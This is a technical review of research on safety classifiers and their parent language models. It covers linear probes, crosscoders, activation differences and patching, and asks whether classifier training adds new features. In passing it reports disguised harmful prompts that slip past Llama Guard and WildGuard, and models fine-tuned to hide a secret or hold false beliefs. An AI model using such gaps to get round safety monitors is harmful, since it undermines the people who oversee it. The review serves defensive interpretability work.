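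Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, found a clearer advantage for fine-tuning. They trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a classifier, using the same dataset of safe and unsafe replies for both. On replies written by the 32B model, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.982 and the classifier 0.995. This means the probe scored a harmful reply below a safe one in 1.8% of pairs, compared with 0.5% for the classifier. The gap was wider when the researchers set thresholds meant to flag 1% of safe replies. The probe caught 90% of harmful replies and flagged 3.9% of safe ones, while the classifier caught 93% and flagged 0.2%. Each probe used a single layer, a disadvantage that SIREN and the prototype method don't have.

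Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest where the advantage of fine-tuning comes from. They studied constitutional classifiers, Anthropic's name for classifiers trained on synthetic examples that follow a written list of permitted and restricted content. Half of their 70,000 training prompts were harmless, and the other half were attempts to get information about biological weapons. They trained probes on the largest model in a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models and compared the probes with classifiers fine-tuned from models of every size in the family.

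The better linear probes outperformed a classifier that takes 2% as much compute to run as the largest model, but not one that takes 9%. Retraining only the largest model's last layer did much better, matching a classifier that takes 25% as much compute and coming close to fine-tuning the largest model in full. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain.

A transformer layer can gather information from many tokens and combine features in ways that a linear probe cannot. So the activations entering the last layer seem to have contained nearly all the information the task needed, though a linear probe could not use all of it. This is evidence that fine-tuning reweighted existing features in the earlier layers, but it may have added a new feature in the last layer. The test prompts included successful attacks on other models, but nobody had designed them to fool these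 detectors.

Anthropic has since tested a linear probe on all layers of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that probes are appealing because they use activations the model already computes and would otherwise discard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the Sonnet 4 probe was nearly as resistant to attacks as small separate classifiers. The probe learned from the scores of a classifier fine-tuned from the same model and needed only about a quarter of the available examples. Production Claude models have already been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the result is weak evidence about what a purely pretrained parent represents.

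### Risk signals at individual tokens

Qwen3Guard-Gen learns from labels on whole texts, which do not mark the words that make a text unsafe. Its activations should still contain some information about individual tokens, because the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that point, and the final verdict has to use those earlier vectors.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, extracted such signals from Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into latents. For each latent they took its highest activation in every text, then compared safe and unsafe texts:

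score = (mean on unsafe − mean on safe) / (standard deviation on unsafe + standard deviation on safe)

They kept the latents with the highest scores, typically 32. A token's risk is the sum of those latents' activations at that token, each multiplied by the latent's score. The procedure uses labels for whole texts but not for individual tokens.

Flagging a text when any token's risk passed a threshold gave an average F1 of 90.8 on three sets of prompts, compared with 84.4 for Qwen3Guard's own verdicts. On three sets of replies, the average was 84.3, compared with 77.7 for Qwen3Guard. That gain came entirely from SafeRLHF, where the scores were 88.8 and 63.2, and Qwen3Guard did better on the other two sets. As with SIREN, some of the improvement may come from matching a benchmark's labels.

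The timing of the flags is better evidence of a token-level signal. Human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 replies, and the method's first flags had a similar distribution of positions. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba trained with token-level labels, tended to flag replies too early.

The parent model has these signals too. Fang and colleagues ran the procedure on plain Qwen3 8B and obtained F1 scores between 80 and 85 on three datasets, using middle or late layers. Flagging everything would score 67 on a balanced dataset. The ninth layer, an early one, scored about 20 points lower than the eighteenth. Jiao and colleagues found that, at every point in the text, SIREN on plain Qwen3 caught more unsafe reasoning traces than the streaming Qwen3Guard. However, that test contained only unsafe traces, so a detector that flagged too readily would have done well.

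*NExT-Guard* is unclear about which model its autoencoders were trained on. The abstract describes autoencoders that others had already trained on public base models, while the experiments section describes one trained on Qwen3Guard itself. If latents learned from the parent are enough to find the risk signals in the classifier, classification training probably kept the parent's features. An autoencoder trained on the classifier, however, could include latents for features that the parent lacks.

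### What a probe can pick up by mistake

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, show how easily a probe can appear to detect harm when it is detecting something else. They studied whether Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard represent the content of disguised harmful prompts. They fitted a probe to 100 harmful and 100 harmless undisguised prompts, then applied it without refitting to 19 disguised versions of the set.

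The researchers first used an ordinary permutation test to check whether the probe's AUROC could be due to chance. The test shuffles the "harmful" and "harmless" labels many times and recomputes the AUROC each time. Because the researchers had picked the layer and token position with the highest score, they again selected the highest-scoring layer and position after every shuffle. The probe passed on 17 of the 19 versions for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard.

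But the harmful prompts also differed in length from the harmless ones, and this difference remained under every disguise. A probe that detected only length could pass, because shuffling the labels breaks the link between label and length. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length, just 6 and 7 versions passed. They then added two more requirements.

| Test | Llama Guard 3 8B | WildGuard 7B |
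|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation test | 17 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Length-matched permutation test | 6 | 7 |
| Also clearly beats the probe's score on unreadable versions | 4 | 4 |
| Also passes on prompts the probe has not seen in any form | 3 | 4 |

The third row uses versions that a general-purpose model from the same family could not restate even once (12 for Llama 3.1 8B and 14 for Mistral 7B Instruct). If the classifiers cannot read them either, any harm the probe appears to find there is an artefact. On that assumption, at least 10 of the 17 original passes for Llama Guard and at least 7 of the 12 for WildGuard were false. The artefacts include the largest effect in the first analysis, in which Llama Guard seemed to represent the harm in 77% of prompts but blocked none.

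A probe trained on the plain form of a prompt, labelled "harmful", might recognise the disguised form without detecting harm in general. For the last row, Zhang and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on half of the prompts and tested it on disguised versions of the other half. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

The same problems can affect a comparison between a parent and its classifier. A probe can read text length equally easily from either model, so a probe that relies on length would make the two look more alike than they are. Jiao and colleagues do not report a length-matched test, so part of the close agreement between their parent and classifier scores could come from length.

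The result that passed all the checks in both classifiers also shows that information about harm can be present in the activations without being reflected in the verdict. For one disguised version, the probe detected harm in about 8 of every 100 harmful prompts that Llama Guard nevertheless labelled safe, and in about 7 for WildGuard. Zhang and colleagues did not alter the activations, so they cannot say whether the rest of the model could have used this information.

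### Applying an old probe to an updated model

Another way to test for reweighting is to fit a probe to a model, fine-tune the model, and apply the old probe unchanged. If it still works, the distinction is still readable along the same direction. Fitting a new probe would show only that the distinction is still readable, possibly along a different direction.

Shire and Kim ran this test on 16 updates to public models, using two datasets for two of the updates, for a total of 18 tests. The updates included instruction tuning and replacing one release with the next, but no classification training. The ranking persisted in every test, and the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

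Shire and Kim had set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, but after the model was updated, that share at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, instruction tuning of Mistral 7B raised it from 1.01% to 15.12%. The large drop occurred between two releases of Mistral 7B Instruct, where the proportion of harmful prompts that the probe caught also fell, from 74% to 37%, although the AUROC barely changed.

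An update can raise or lower all the scores by the same amount, which preserves their ranking but changes how many prompts exceed a fixed threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution. A threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If the update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the AUROC doesn't change.

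Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Using only the new mean and standard deviation of the scores for harmless prompts, Shire and Kim reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 tests across different layers. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target without new labels.

Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and the probe's false-positive rate at the worst layer rose to 1.6 times its target. The same amount of training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, raised it to 21 times the target. Most of the resulting shift in the activations was not along the probe's direction, but the part that was along it was larger than a random shift would usually produce. Classification training also uses safety data, so it might move the scores in a similar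 way. Anyone who applies a parent's probe to its classifier should therefore compare AUROCs or reset the threshold, because at the old threshold a simple shift in scores could look like lost knowledge.

### Does the probe find the distinction or build it?

Defenders of the addition view can reply that a probe also learns from labels, so it may construct the distinction it appears to find. Testing on new prompts rules out memorisation, but it doesn't rule out this possibility. A parent might represent weapons, requests for instructions and hostile language separately, without combining them into harmfulness. A probe could then learn the combination from its labels and still work on new prompts. The objection is more serious for SIREN, whose final network could compute something like the third coordinate of case C, the toy change that marked requests with a harmful topic.

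Several results limit how much of a probe's success can come from the probe itself rather than the model. Chrabąszcz and colleagues applied their prototype method to OLMo 2 7B at different points in its training. The F1 score rose from 54 after 1 billion tokens of pretraining to 72 after 40 billion. The labels and the method were the same both times, so the improvement came from the model. Their method also needs very little fitting, and remained competitive with about 1,000 labelled examples. A version for Llama 8B Instruct that used ordinary distances to the two averages, without the matrix Σ, still had an average F1 of 84 when it combined several layers.

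Probes can also work on models they were not trained on, without new labels. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, described each text by the angles between its activations and those of 600 reference texts, which gives every model the same 600 coordinates. They trained probes on general chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to predict whether Llama Guard 3 8B would label a reply unsafe. When they moved a probe to another model without retraining, choosing the one that transferred best among the other models, the average AUROC was 0.86 on one dataset and 0.84 on another. Probes trained and tested on the same model scored 0.95 and 0.88. Much of the distinction that Llama Guard draws must therefore be present, in a similar arrangement, in models that never had its training.

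Some evidence does suggest that fine-tuning adds this ability, but it comes from instruction tuning. OLMo 2's score rose by only 6 points between 40 billion and 5 trillion tokens of pretraining, then by another 10 with supervised fine-tuning. By contrast, Shire and Kim refitted probes after instruction tuning and found a median gain in AUROC of just 0.006. Different test data probably explains much of this gap. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that pretrained models did well on text like the probe's training data and worse on other benchmarks, while Shire and Kim tested their probes on the same kind of text they had trained them on. Instruction tuning may make an existing distinction hold across more kinds of text. Llama Guard 3 skipped instruction tuning, so it may have had to gain some of that generality from classification training.

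The reply is strongest for policy categories. Nearly all of these comparisons test only for the distinction between harmful and harmless text, which training on ordinary writing encourages a model to learn in many ways. Fang and colleagues found individual latents in Qwen3Guard that detect violence, sexual content, privacy violations or criminal planning, but they report no matching test on plain Qwen3, so those latents could be inherited from the parent or new in the classifier.

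## Does the classifier have features its parent lacks?

To tell whether the latents that Fang and colleagues found in Qwen3Guard are new, we need to describe it and its parent in the same terms. A method called the crosscoder can do this, but a search found no crosscoder trained on a safety classifier and its own parent. The published crosscoder results cover chat tuning, models that researchers deliberately trained on narrow or false material, and pairs of unrelated models.

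### One dictionary for two models

Crosscoders extend sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rests on the idea that a model represents far more features than its activation vector has coordinates, with only a few of them active at any one token. It rebuilds the vector h as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

fⱼ = max(0, aⱼ · h + cⱼ)

ĥ = b + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ

Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Its activation fⱼ is zero for most tokens, and its decoder vector dⱼ is the direction it adds to ĥ when active. Training adjusts these quantities so that ĥ stays close to h while few latents are active. Researchers then name a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active.

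Separate autoencoders for the parent and the classifier would be hard to compare, because two training runs can divide the same activations into different latents. An autoencoder trained on the parent alone, like the one Chopra used on Gemma, has no latents for features that only the classifier has.

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to get around this. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe the version for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. It reads both models' activations at the same layer and token, and computes a single activation for each latent:

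fⱼ = max(0, aⱼ · h_parent + a′ⱼ · h_tuned + cⱼ)

Each latent has two decoder vectors, pⱼ for the parent and qⱼ for the fine-tuned model:

ĥ_parent = b + Σⱼ fⱼ pⱼ

ĥ_tuned = b′ + Σⱼ fⱼ qⱼ

In the original version, training minimises

L = ½‖h_parent − ĥ_parent‖ + ½‖h_tuned − ĥ_tuned‖ + μ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖pⱼ‖ + ‖qⱼ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations. The third is the sparsity penalty, and μ sets its weight.

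If a latent helps to rebuild only one of the models, its vector for the other should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

R = ½ [1 + (‖q‖ − ‖p‖) / max(‖p‖, ‖q‖)]

Minder and colleagues call a latent exclusive to the fine-tuned model if R is at least 0.9, exclusive to the parent if R is at most 0.1, and shared if R is between 0.4 and 0.6. Here are the results an ideal crosscoder would give for the four toy changes introduced earlier.

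| Case | Latent | ‖p‖ | ‖q‖ | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: only the readout changes | Harmful topic | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B: the harm coordinate triples | Harmful topic | 1 | 3 | 0.83 |
| C: a new coordinate appears | Request about a harmful topic | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D: the request coordinate vanishes | Request | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Case A can't be detected because both models have the same activations at this layer. Case C gets the highest possible value even though the parent represents both the harmful topic and the request. The parent lacks only a single direction that represents the two together.

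### How a shared feature can look exclusive

Lindsey and colleagues found latents with almost no parent vector, which suggested that fine-tuning had introduced those concepts. When Minder and colleagues trained the same kind of crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, 3,176 of its 73,728 latents looked exclusive to the chat model. Most of these were artifacts of the sparsity penalty, which produced them in two ways.

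One is complete shrinkage, where the penalty removes a vector that the parent does use. Take the harmful-topic latent in case B, with p = (1, 0), q = (3, 0) and an activation of 1. Suppose the crosscoder's error on the rest of each model's activation vector has length 20 and is at right angles to the harm coordinate. Setting p to zero increases the parent's error from 20 to √(20² + 1²), or about 20.025. This adds half of that increase, 0.0125, to the loss. It also reduces the penalty by μ × 1, which is 0.036 at the weight that Minder and colleagues used for Llama 3.2 1B. The total loss is therefore lower without the parent's vector.

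Training shortens the fine-tuned model's vector, q, to about half its length but does not remove it, because removing it would add 0.112 to the loss and subtract only 0.108. R rises from 0.83 to 1, so a feature that fine-tuning only amplified now appears to be new.

The push towards zero comes from adding the two lengths. A sparse autoencoder trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end would instead penalise the length of the joined decoder vector, √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16. Setting the parent's part to zero would reduce that length by only about 0.16, but would reduce the crosscoder's sum by 1.

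The other route is latent decoupling, where one concept becomes two latents. Suppose the parent represents theft when a text mentions it explicitly, and the classifier also represents it, along the same direction, when a text only hints at it. An ideal dictionary would have a shared latent for explicit mentions and a classifier-only latent for hints. But the crosscoder can achieve exactly the same loss with a classifier-only latent for both and a parent-only latent for explicit mentions. The reconstructions are identical, and so is the penalty, because it depends only on the total length of the active vectors. The classifier then appears to have a new concept of theft, although it has only become sensitive to hints.

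In Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a latent exclusive to the chat model pointed in almost the same direction as one exclusive to the parent (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. The two models seem to encode these concepts in the same way but activate them on different text, so neither "new" nor "unchanged" describes them very well.

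### Two remedies

The first remedy replaces the penalty on the length of decoder vectors with a limit on the number of active latents. For a batch of n inputs, a BatchTopK crosscoder keeps the n × k strongest latent activations and sets the others to zero. Because its loss has no term for decoder length, shrinking the parent's vector no longer lowers the loss directly. The limit also discourages decoupling, because on a text that names a theft, the shared latent uses one of the n × k activations and the decoupled pair uses two.

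The second remedy, latent scaling, checks a suspicious latent after training. It finds the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits the parent's activations, by minimising

Σₓ ‖β f(x) q − h_parent(x)‖²

and then does the same for the fine-tuned model. The ratio of the two values, ν = β_parent/β_tuned, is near 0 for a feature that only the fine-tuned model has and near 1 for one that both have equally. In case B, the harm coordinate is a third as large in the parent, so ν is 1/3. In the theft example, if 70% of the texts that activate the classifier's latent name the theft, ν is about 0.7.

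Minder and colleagues compute the ratio twice. The first ratio tests for the latent in the part of the parent's activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, where a shrunken feature would end up. The second tests for it in the part that the crosscoder did rebuild, where a decoupled feature would be. They accept a latent as specific to the fine-tuned model if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. Neither the case B latent nor the theft latent meets this standard.

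The table shows what the two kinds of crosscoder found in five comparisons. A latent counts as false here if its scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuning | Exclusive latents, original penalty | Of these, false | Exclusive latents, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
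| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows matter most for safety classifiers, because they involve specialised training of a model that could already follow instructions. They suggest that such training adds few features or none. But a count of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on the cut-off for R. The BatchTopK crosscoder for the medical model still had 13 latents with scaling ratios below 0.2, so it did find something specific to that model, though less cleanly separated. In Gemma's chat comparison, BatchTopK found fewer supposedly exclusive latents than the original penalty did but more genuine ones, with 301 latents below 0.2 against 13.

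### What chat tuning added to Gemma

A latent can be specific to a model without affecting its output. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues took the parent's activations at the middle layer, added the chat model's version of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

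Including every latent shrank the gap over the first nine tokens of a reply (not counting the first) by 78%. The researchers then ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest R. The top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%, so the latents that looked most specific to the chat model accounted for much of its behaviour. With the original penalty, ranking latents by R did not identify the influential ones.

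Over whole replies, all the latents together closed 59% of the gap. Swapping in the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. The dictionary therefore left out much of what fine-tuning changed, and the omitted part could contain a new feature.

Some of the chat-specific latents closely resemble content policy categories. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to prejudice. Its activation was about 48 for a user's remark about disliking French people and zero for a question about building a bomb. This is the best evidence so far that safety-related training can give a model separate features for separate kinds of harm. But it comes from chat tuning, which includes learning to refuse, and a classifier may need different boundaries.

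It also doesn't show that the features are new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature learned during fine-tuning from an old one that has become active on different texts. The second possibility is plausible for refusal, since *SafeEvo* found refusal circuits in models with no safety training. A linear probe on the parent could help distinguish the two. If it can already separate prejudiced remarks from other harmful text, chat tuning probably gave an existing distinction a new role.

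About 40% of the chat-specific latents were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. When the researchers replaced the parent's activations with the chat model's at only those tokens, they matched or slightly beat the result from using the most chat-specific half of the latents. A crosscoder for a safety classifier would therefore need training text in the classifier's own template. Llama Guard gives its verdict at the end of a long template, so a crosscoder trained on ordinary web pages could miss the positions where the model combines the policy with the conversation.

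### Why narrow training is hard to see

BatchTopK reduces false positives but makes genuine exclusive latents harder to find. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model.

Kassem and colleagues argue in their Delta-Crosscoder paper that narrow fine-tuning makes this worse. The features it changes are active on few texts and account for little of the activation vector, even when they strongly affect behaviour. Ordinary features such as grammar and topic are active all the time and fill the limited places. This could partly explain the zeros for medical and reasoning training.

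Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss for the difference between the two models. Write Δ for h_tuned − h_parent, P and Q for the matrices whose columns are the decoder vectors p and q, and z for the latent activations. The extra term is

L_Δ = ‖Δ − (Q − P) z′‖²

where z′ is z with the shared latents set to zero. Kassem and colleagues reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and give them a larger share of the active places. Shared latents help to rebuild each model's activations, but only the other 80% can account for the difference. The full loss combines the usual reconstruction error, the sparsity constraint and L_Δ, which has a weight of 0.005.

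Kassem and colleagues included answers from both models in the training text, because text written by the fine-tuned model is more likely to activate whatever fine-tuning changed. They drew 200,000 prompts from general data, had the parent answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran every prompt and answer through both models. These prompts and answers made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

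The ten test models had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Six had learned to give harmful advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports, two had been trained to treat false facts as true, one had been trained to withhold a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norm. They counted a success if adding or subtracting one of these latents changed the behaviour in question and the texts that most activated that latent were relevant. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. An earlier design with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

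Kassem and colleagues also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used a simpler relative norm, ‖q‖/(‖p‖ + ‖q‖), which is also 0.5 for vectors of equal length. Every non-shared latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents consistently changed the model's behaviour, so the method does not seem to produce false differences.

It may not find features that the parent lacks, because L_Δ depends only on the difference between q and p. In case B, Δ is (2, 0) for a text with a harmful topic. A latent with p = (1, 0) and q = (3, 0) fits this exactly, but so does one with p = (−1, 0) and q = (1, 0), where p and q have the same length. The reconstruction terms restrict p and q but do not fully determine them, because other latents can make up the rest of each activation vector.

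The reported norms suggest that this matters in practice. For a model with a false belief about a Kansas abortion vote, Kassem and colleagues report a relative norm of 52.5, presumably a percentage, for the most extreme latent. The fine-tuned model's vector would then be only about 11% longer than the parent's. The cosine similarity between the two models' vectors was typically around 0.2, so the vectors differed much more in direction than in length. Delta-Crosscoder gives good evidence of where a fine-tuned model differs from its parent and which differences affect its behaviour, but it does not show that the parent lacked the features involved.

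In the models trained on harmful advice, Kassem and colleagues found a second latent that controls refusal. Adding its vector made the models refuse harmless questions, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful requests. Adding it to the parent also made the parent refuse, so training on bad advice had altered a mechanism that the parent's later layers could already use, as the reweighting view predicts.

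The number of latents that account for the new behaviour also depends on the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary of about 18,000 latents, one or two typically accounted for it. In a dictionary of about 114,000, there were around six related latents, each linked to a different kind of harmful behaviour. A finding that a classifier has twelve new features, for example, would therefore mean little without the dictionary's size.

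### Exclusive features that both models seem to have

Calling a latent "exclusive" to one model can be misleading. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared two unrelated models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, using a dedicated-feature crosscoder. This type of crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into latents for the first model, latents for the second and shared latents. The design sets an exclusive latent's decoder vector to exactly zero for the other model, so the relative norm is not evidence that the other model lacks the feature. Researchers have to test exclusivity in some other way.

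In some successful cases, the method found a latent exclusive to Qwen that controlled whether the model repeated Chinese Communist Party positions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, and one exclusive to Llama that controlled claims of American superiority. Each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

But each exclusive section had room for 6,553 latents, and Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of these did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. They asked a Claude model to flag latents that might matter for safety or ideology, and it flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. The great majority concerned ordinary safety topics. Latents for instructions on making dangerous chemicals or explosives appeared only in Qwen's section, and latents for hate speech only in Llama's. Latents for hacking, sexual content and attempts to bypass safety measures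 appeared in both. Yet the two models refused such requests in similar ways.

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that both models may produce the same safety behaviour, one with a single latent and the other with a combination of several. They claim only that a representation is exclusive to one model, not that the other model lacks the concept.

They also tried to check exclusivity independently. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's vector, and asked a Claude model whether adding the vector had the same effect in both. The political latents scored 5 out of 5 for exclusivity, but so did latents for hiking trails, winter weather and installing software on Linux. Qwen very likely has a representation of hiking trails, so a perfect score may often mean only that the translation failed.

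A parent and its classifier are much easier to compare because they start from the same weights, so no translation between them is necessary. But Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method struggled in preliminary tests on a model and its fine-tuned version. Its results also varied between training runs. Of the three runs with the largest exclusive sections, all contained the broad latent for Chinese political positions, but two contained the one for American superiority. If a crosscoder found a hate-speech latent exclusive to Llama Guard, it would count as a new feature only if it recurred in several runs and a probe failed to find it in the parent.

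### Averaging the differences

A much simpler method needs no dictionary at all. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions t, they averaged the difference at the middle layer:

D_t = average over texts of [h_tuned − h_parent at position t]

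Differences that vary from text to text tend to cancel out, and whatever fine-tuning adds to every text remains.

The researchers interpreted D_t in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt designed so that the model's next word shows what a vector represents. For a version of Gemma 3 1B trained on false facts about baking, the most likely word was "Culinary", with a probability of 0.52, although the texts had nothing to do with cooking. Second, they added D_t to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained to prefer cats wrote about a cosy cat coffee.

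To check that they were not reading too much into such examples, the researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Using up to five prompts to the model and its parent, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation differences did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The researchers favour overfitting as the explanation for this clear trace, rather than a strong new feature built by narrow training. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing "baking" whatever the text. They tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along D_t with the parent's. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents became worse, so the constant signal had been useful there. On ordinary text, predictions improved for a Qwen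 and a Llama model, as expected from overfitting. The result for Gemma 3 1B was unclear, because replacing almost any direction in that model did some harm.

Varying the training data weakened the trace. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts reduced it substantially, and when there were equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. In a small Llama model, the one-to-ten mix reduced the trace to the level of the control, but the model also learned the false facts less well, so part of the trace may have reflected real learning. Chat tuning, which covers a wide range of subjects, left little or no trace.

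Safety classifiers fall between these extremes. Their training texts cover many subjects, and many are harmless, so a constant signal for "weapons" or "crime" would not help. But their format hardly varies, since every Llama Guard example uses the same kind of template. An average difference would probably show that the model had become a classifier, but little about its policy.

A more basic limit is that a feature active only on unsafe text contributes almost nothing to an average over ordinary web pages. The new coordinate in case C would not show up in that average at all.

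A small change would adapt the method to classifiers. Let E be the average of h_classifier − h_parent over unsafe texts, minus the same average over safe texts. The subtraction cancels any shift that is the same for all texts. For the four toy prompts, E is (2, 0) in case B and (0, 0, 0.5) in case C. The parent's difference between unsafe and safe prompts is (1, 0). E points in the same direction in case B, as expected if training amplified an existing feature, and is at right angles to it in case C. In real data, E could also pick up differences in length between safe and unsafe texts, the artefact that Zhang and colleagues found in their probes, so the two sets would need matching lengths.

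### What to expect from a safety classifier

Indirect evidence suggests that the classifier has few features its parent lacks. Specialised training in medicine or reasoning produced no latents clearly exclusive to the trained model by the stricter method, and classification is a narrower task than either. Jiao and colleagues also found that a readout fitted to a classifier's activations scored less than a point higher than one fitted to its parent's. Neither result rules out a few new latents for particular policy categories, because the crosscoders might have missed them and the readout tested only for harm in general.

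The answer may also differ between classifiers. Chat tuning gave Gemma separate latents for several kinds of refusal. Qwen3Guard could inherit similar features from its instruction-tuned parent, but Llama Guard 3 was tuned from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and would have to form them itself or work without them. If classifiers do need such features, a crosscoder should find more exclusive latents in Llama Guard 3 than in Qwen3Guard. The crosscoder would have to compare Llama Guard 3 8B with the pretrained model, because the 97 latents exclusive to the Instruct version could otherwise look like features the classifier had lost.

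Some of the classifier's new latents may be shortcuts that have little to do with the policy. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) argues that guard models come to rely on shortcut features because predicting a label is such a narrow objective, and that their verdicts depend too much on where in a text the evidence of harm appears. Its alternative, LLaDA-Guard, scores how well each label explains the whole text, and it had the best average rank across seven benchmarks that it had not trained on. These results do not show which features ordinary classifiers use, but if the argument is right, some latents found only in a classifier could represent alarming phrases or typical attack formats.

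Llama Guard's policy is in its prompt, so a researcher can test this directly by deleting the violated category. The correct verdict then changes from "unsafe" to "safe" while the conversation stays the same. A latent that represents a policy violation should become inactive. If a latent stays active, it represents something in the conversation itself, such as its subject or wording, which the parent is more likely to have represented already. To test whether a latent affects the verdict, the researcher could add its vector to the parent's activations, run them through the classifier's remaining layers, and measure how much the verdict margin changes.

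## Do the same components do the work?

Even without new features, a classifier could use different parts of the network than its parent does. Fine-tuning normally keeps a model's layout, so researchers can compare each attention head and MLP layer in the classifier with its counterpart in the parent. Chen and colleagues did this for six safety classifiers in *LongGuard*. Their data support the reweighting view, though less firmly than their conclusion suggests.

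### Recording attention and intervening on it

At the position where a classifier gives its answer, each head mixes the value vectors of the tokens up to that point, using attention weights that sum to 1. The total weight on a passage's tokens is the share of the head's attention that goes to that passage.

This share is easy to record in both models, but it measures only where a head gets information. Training that changes the value vectors can alter a head's output without changing its attention. NVIDIA trained both the query and value matrices of Nemotron Safety Guard v3, so comparing attention would miss part of the change. Attention can also look the same when behaviour differs. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), a study of chat models that comply with harmful requests, attention statistics did not explain when the models complied, although switching off carefully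 selected heads reduced compliance.

Ablation means switching off a component to test whether the model needs it. Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) explains patching with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both, then runs the second prompt again with one activation copied from the first. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

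Researchers can also copy activations between a parent and its fine-tuned version, as Prakash and colleagues did. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) explains that copying from the fine-tuned model into the parent tests whether the activations are enough to produce the new behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour survives without the fine-tuned model's activations.

The toy model from earlier shows why both directions are useful. The parent's verdict margin for "How do I steal a car?" is 0.5. It rises to 2.5 after the changes in cases A and B, and also in case C if the classifier gives the new coordinate a weight of 2. The table shows the margin after copying the whole activation vector.

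| Change | Classifier's vector in the parent | Parent's vector in the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A: new readout | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B: stronger harm coordinate | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| C: new coordinate | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Patching can distinguish the three cases, which the outputs alone cannot do. The result for case C assumes that the parent's readout ignores the new coordinate. In a real model, the parent's later layers may respond to a direction that the parent never produces, as happened with the parent of the model with false beliefs about baking. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) warns that patching can mislead when it activates such dormant pathways or puts a model into a state it would never normally reach.

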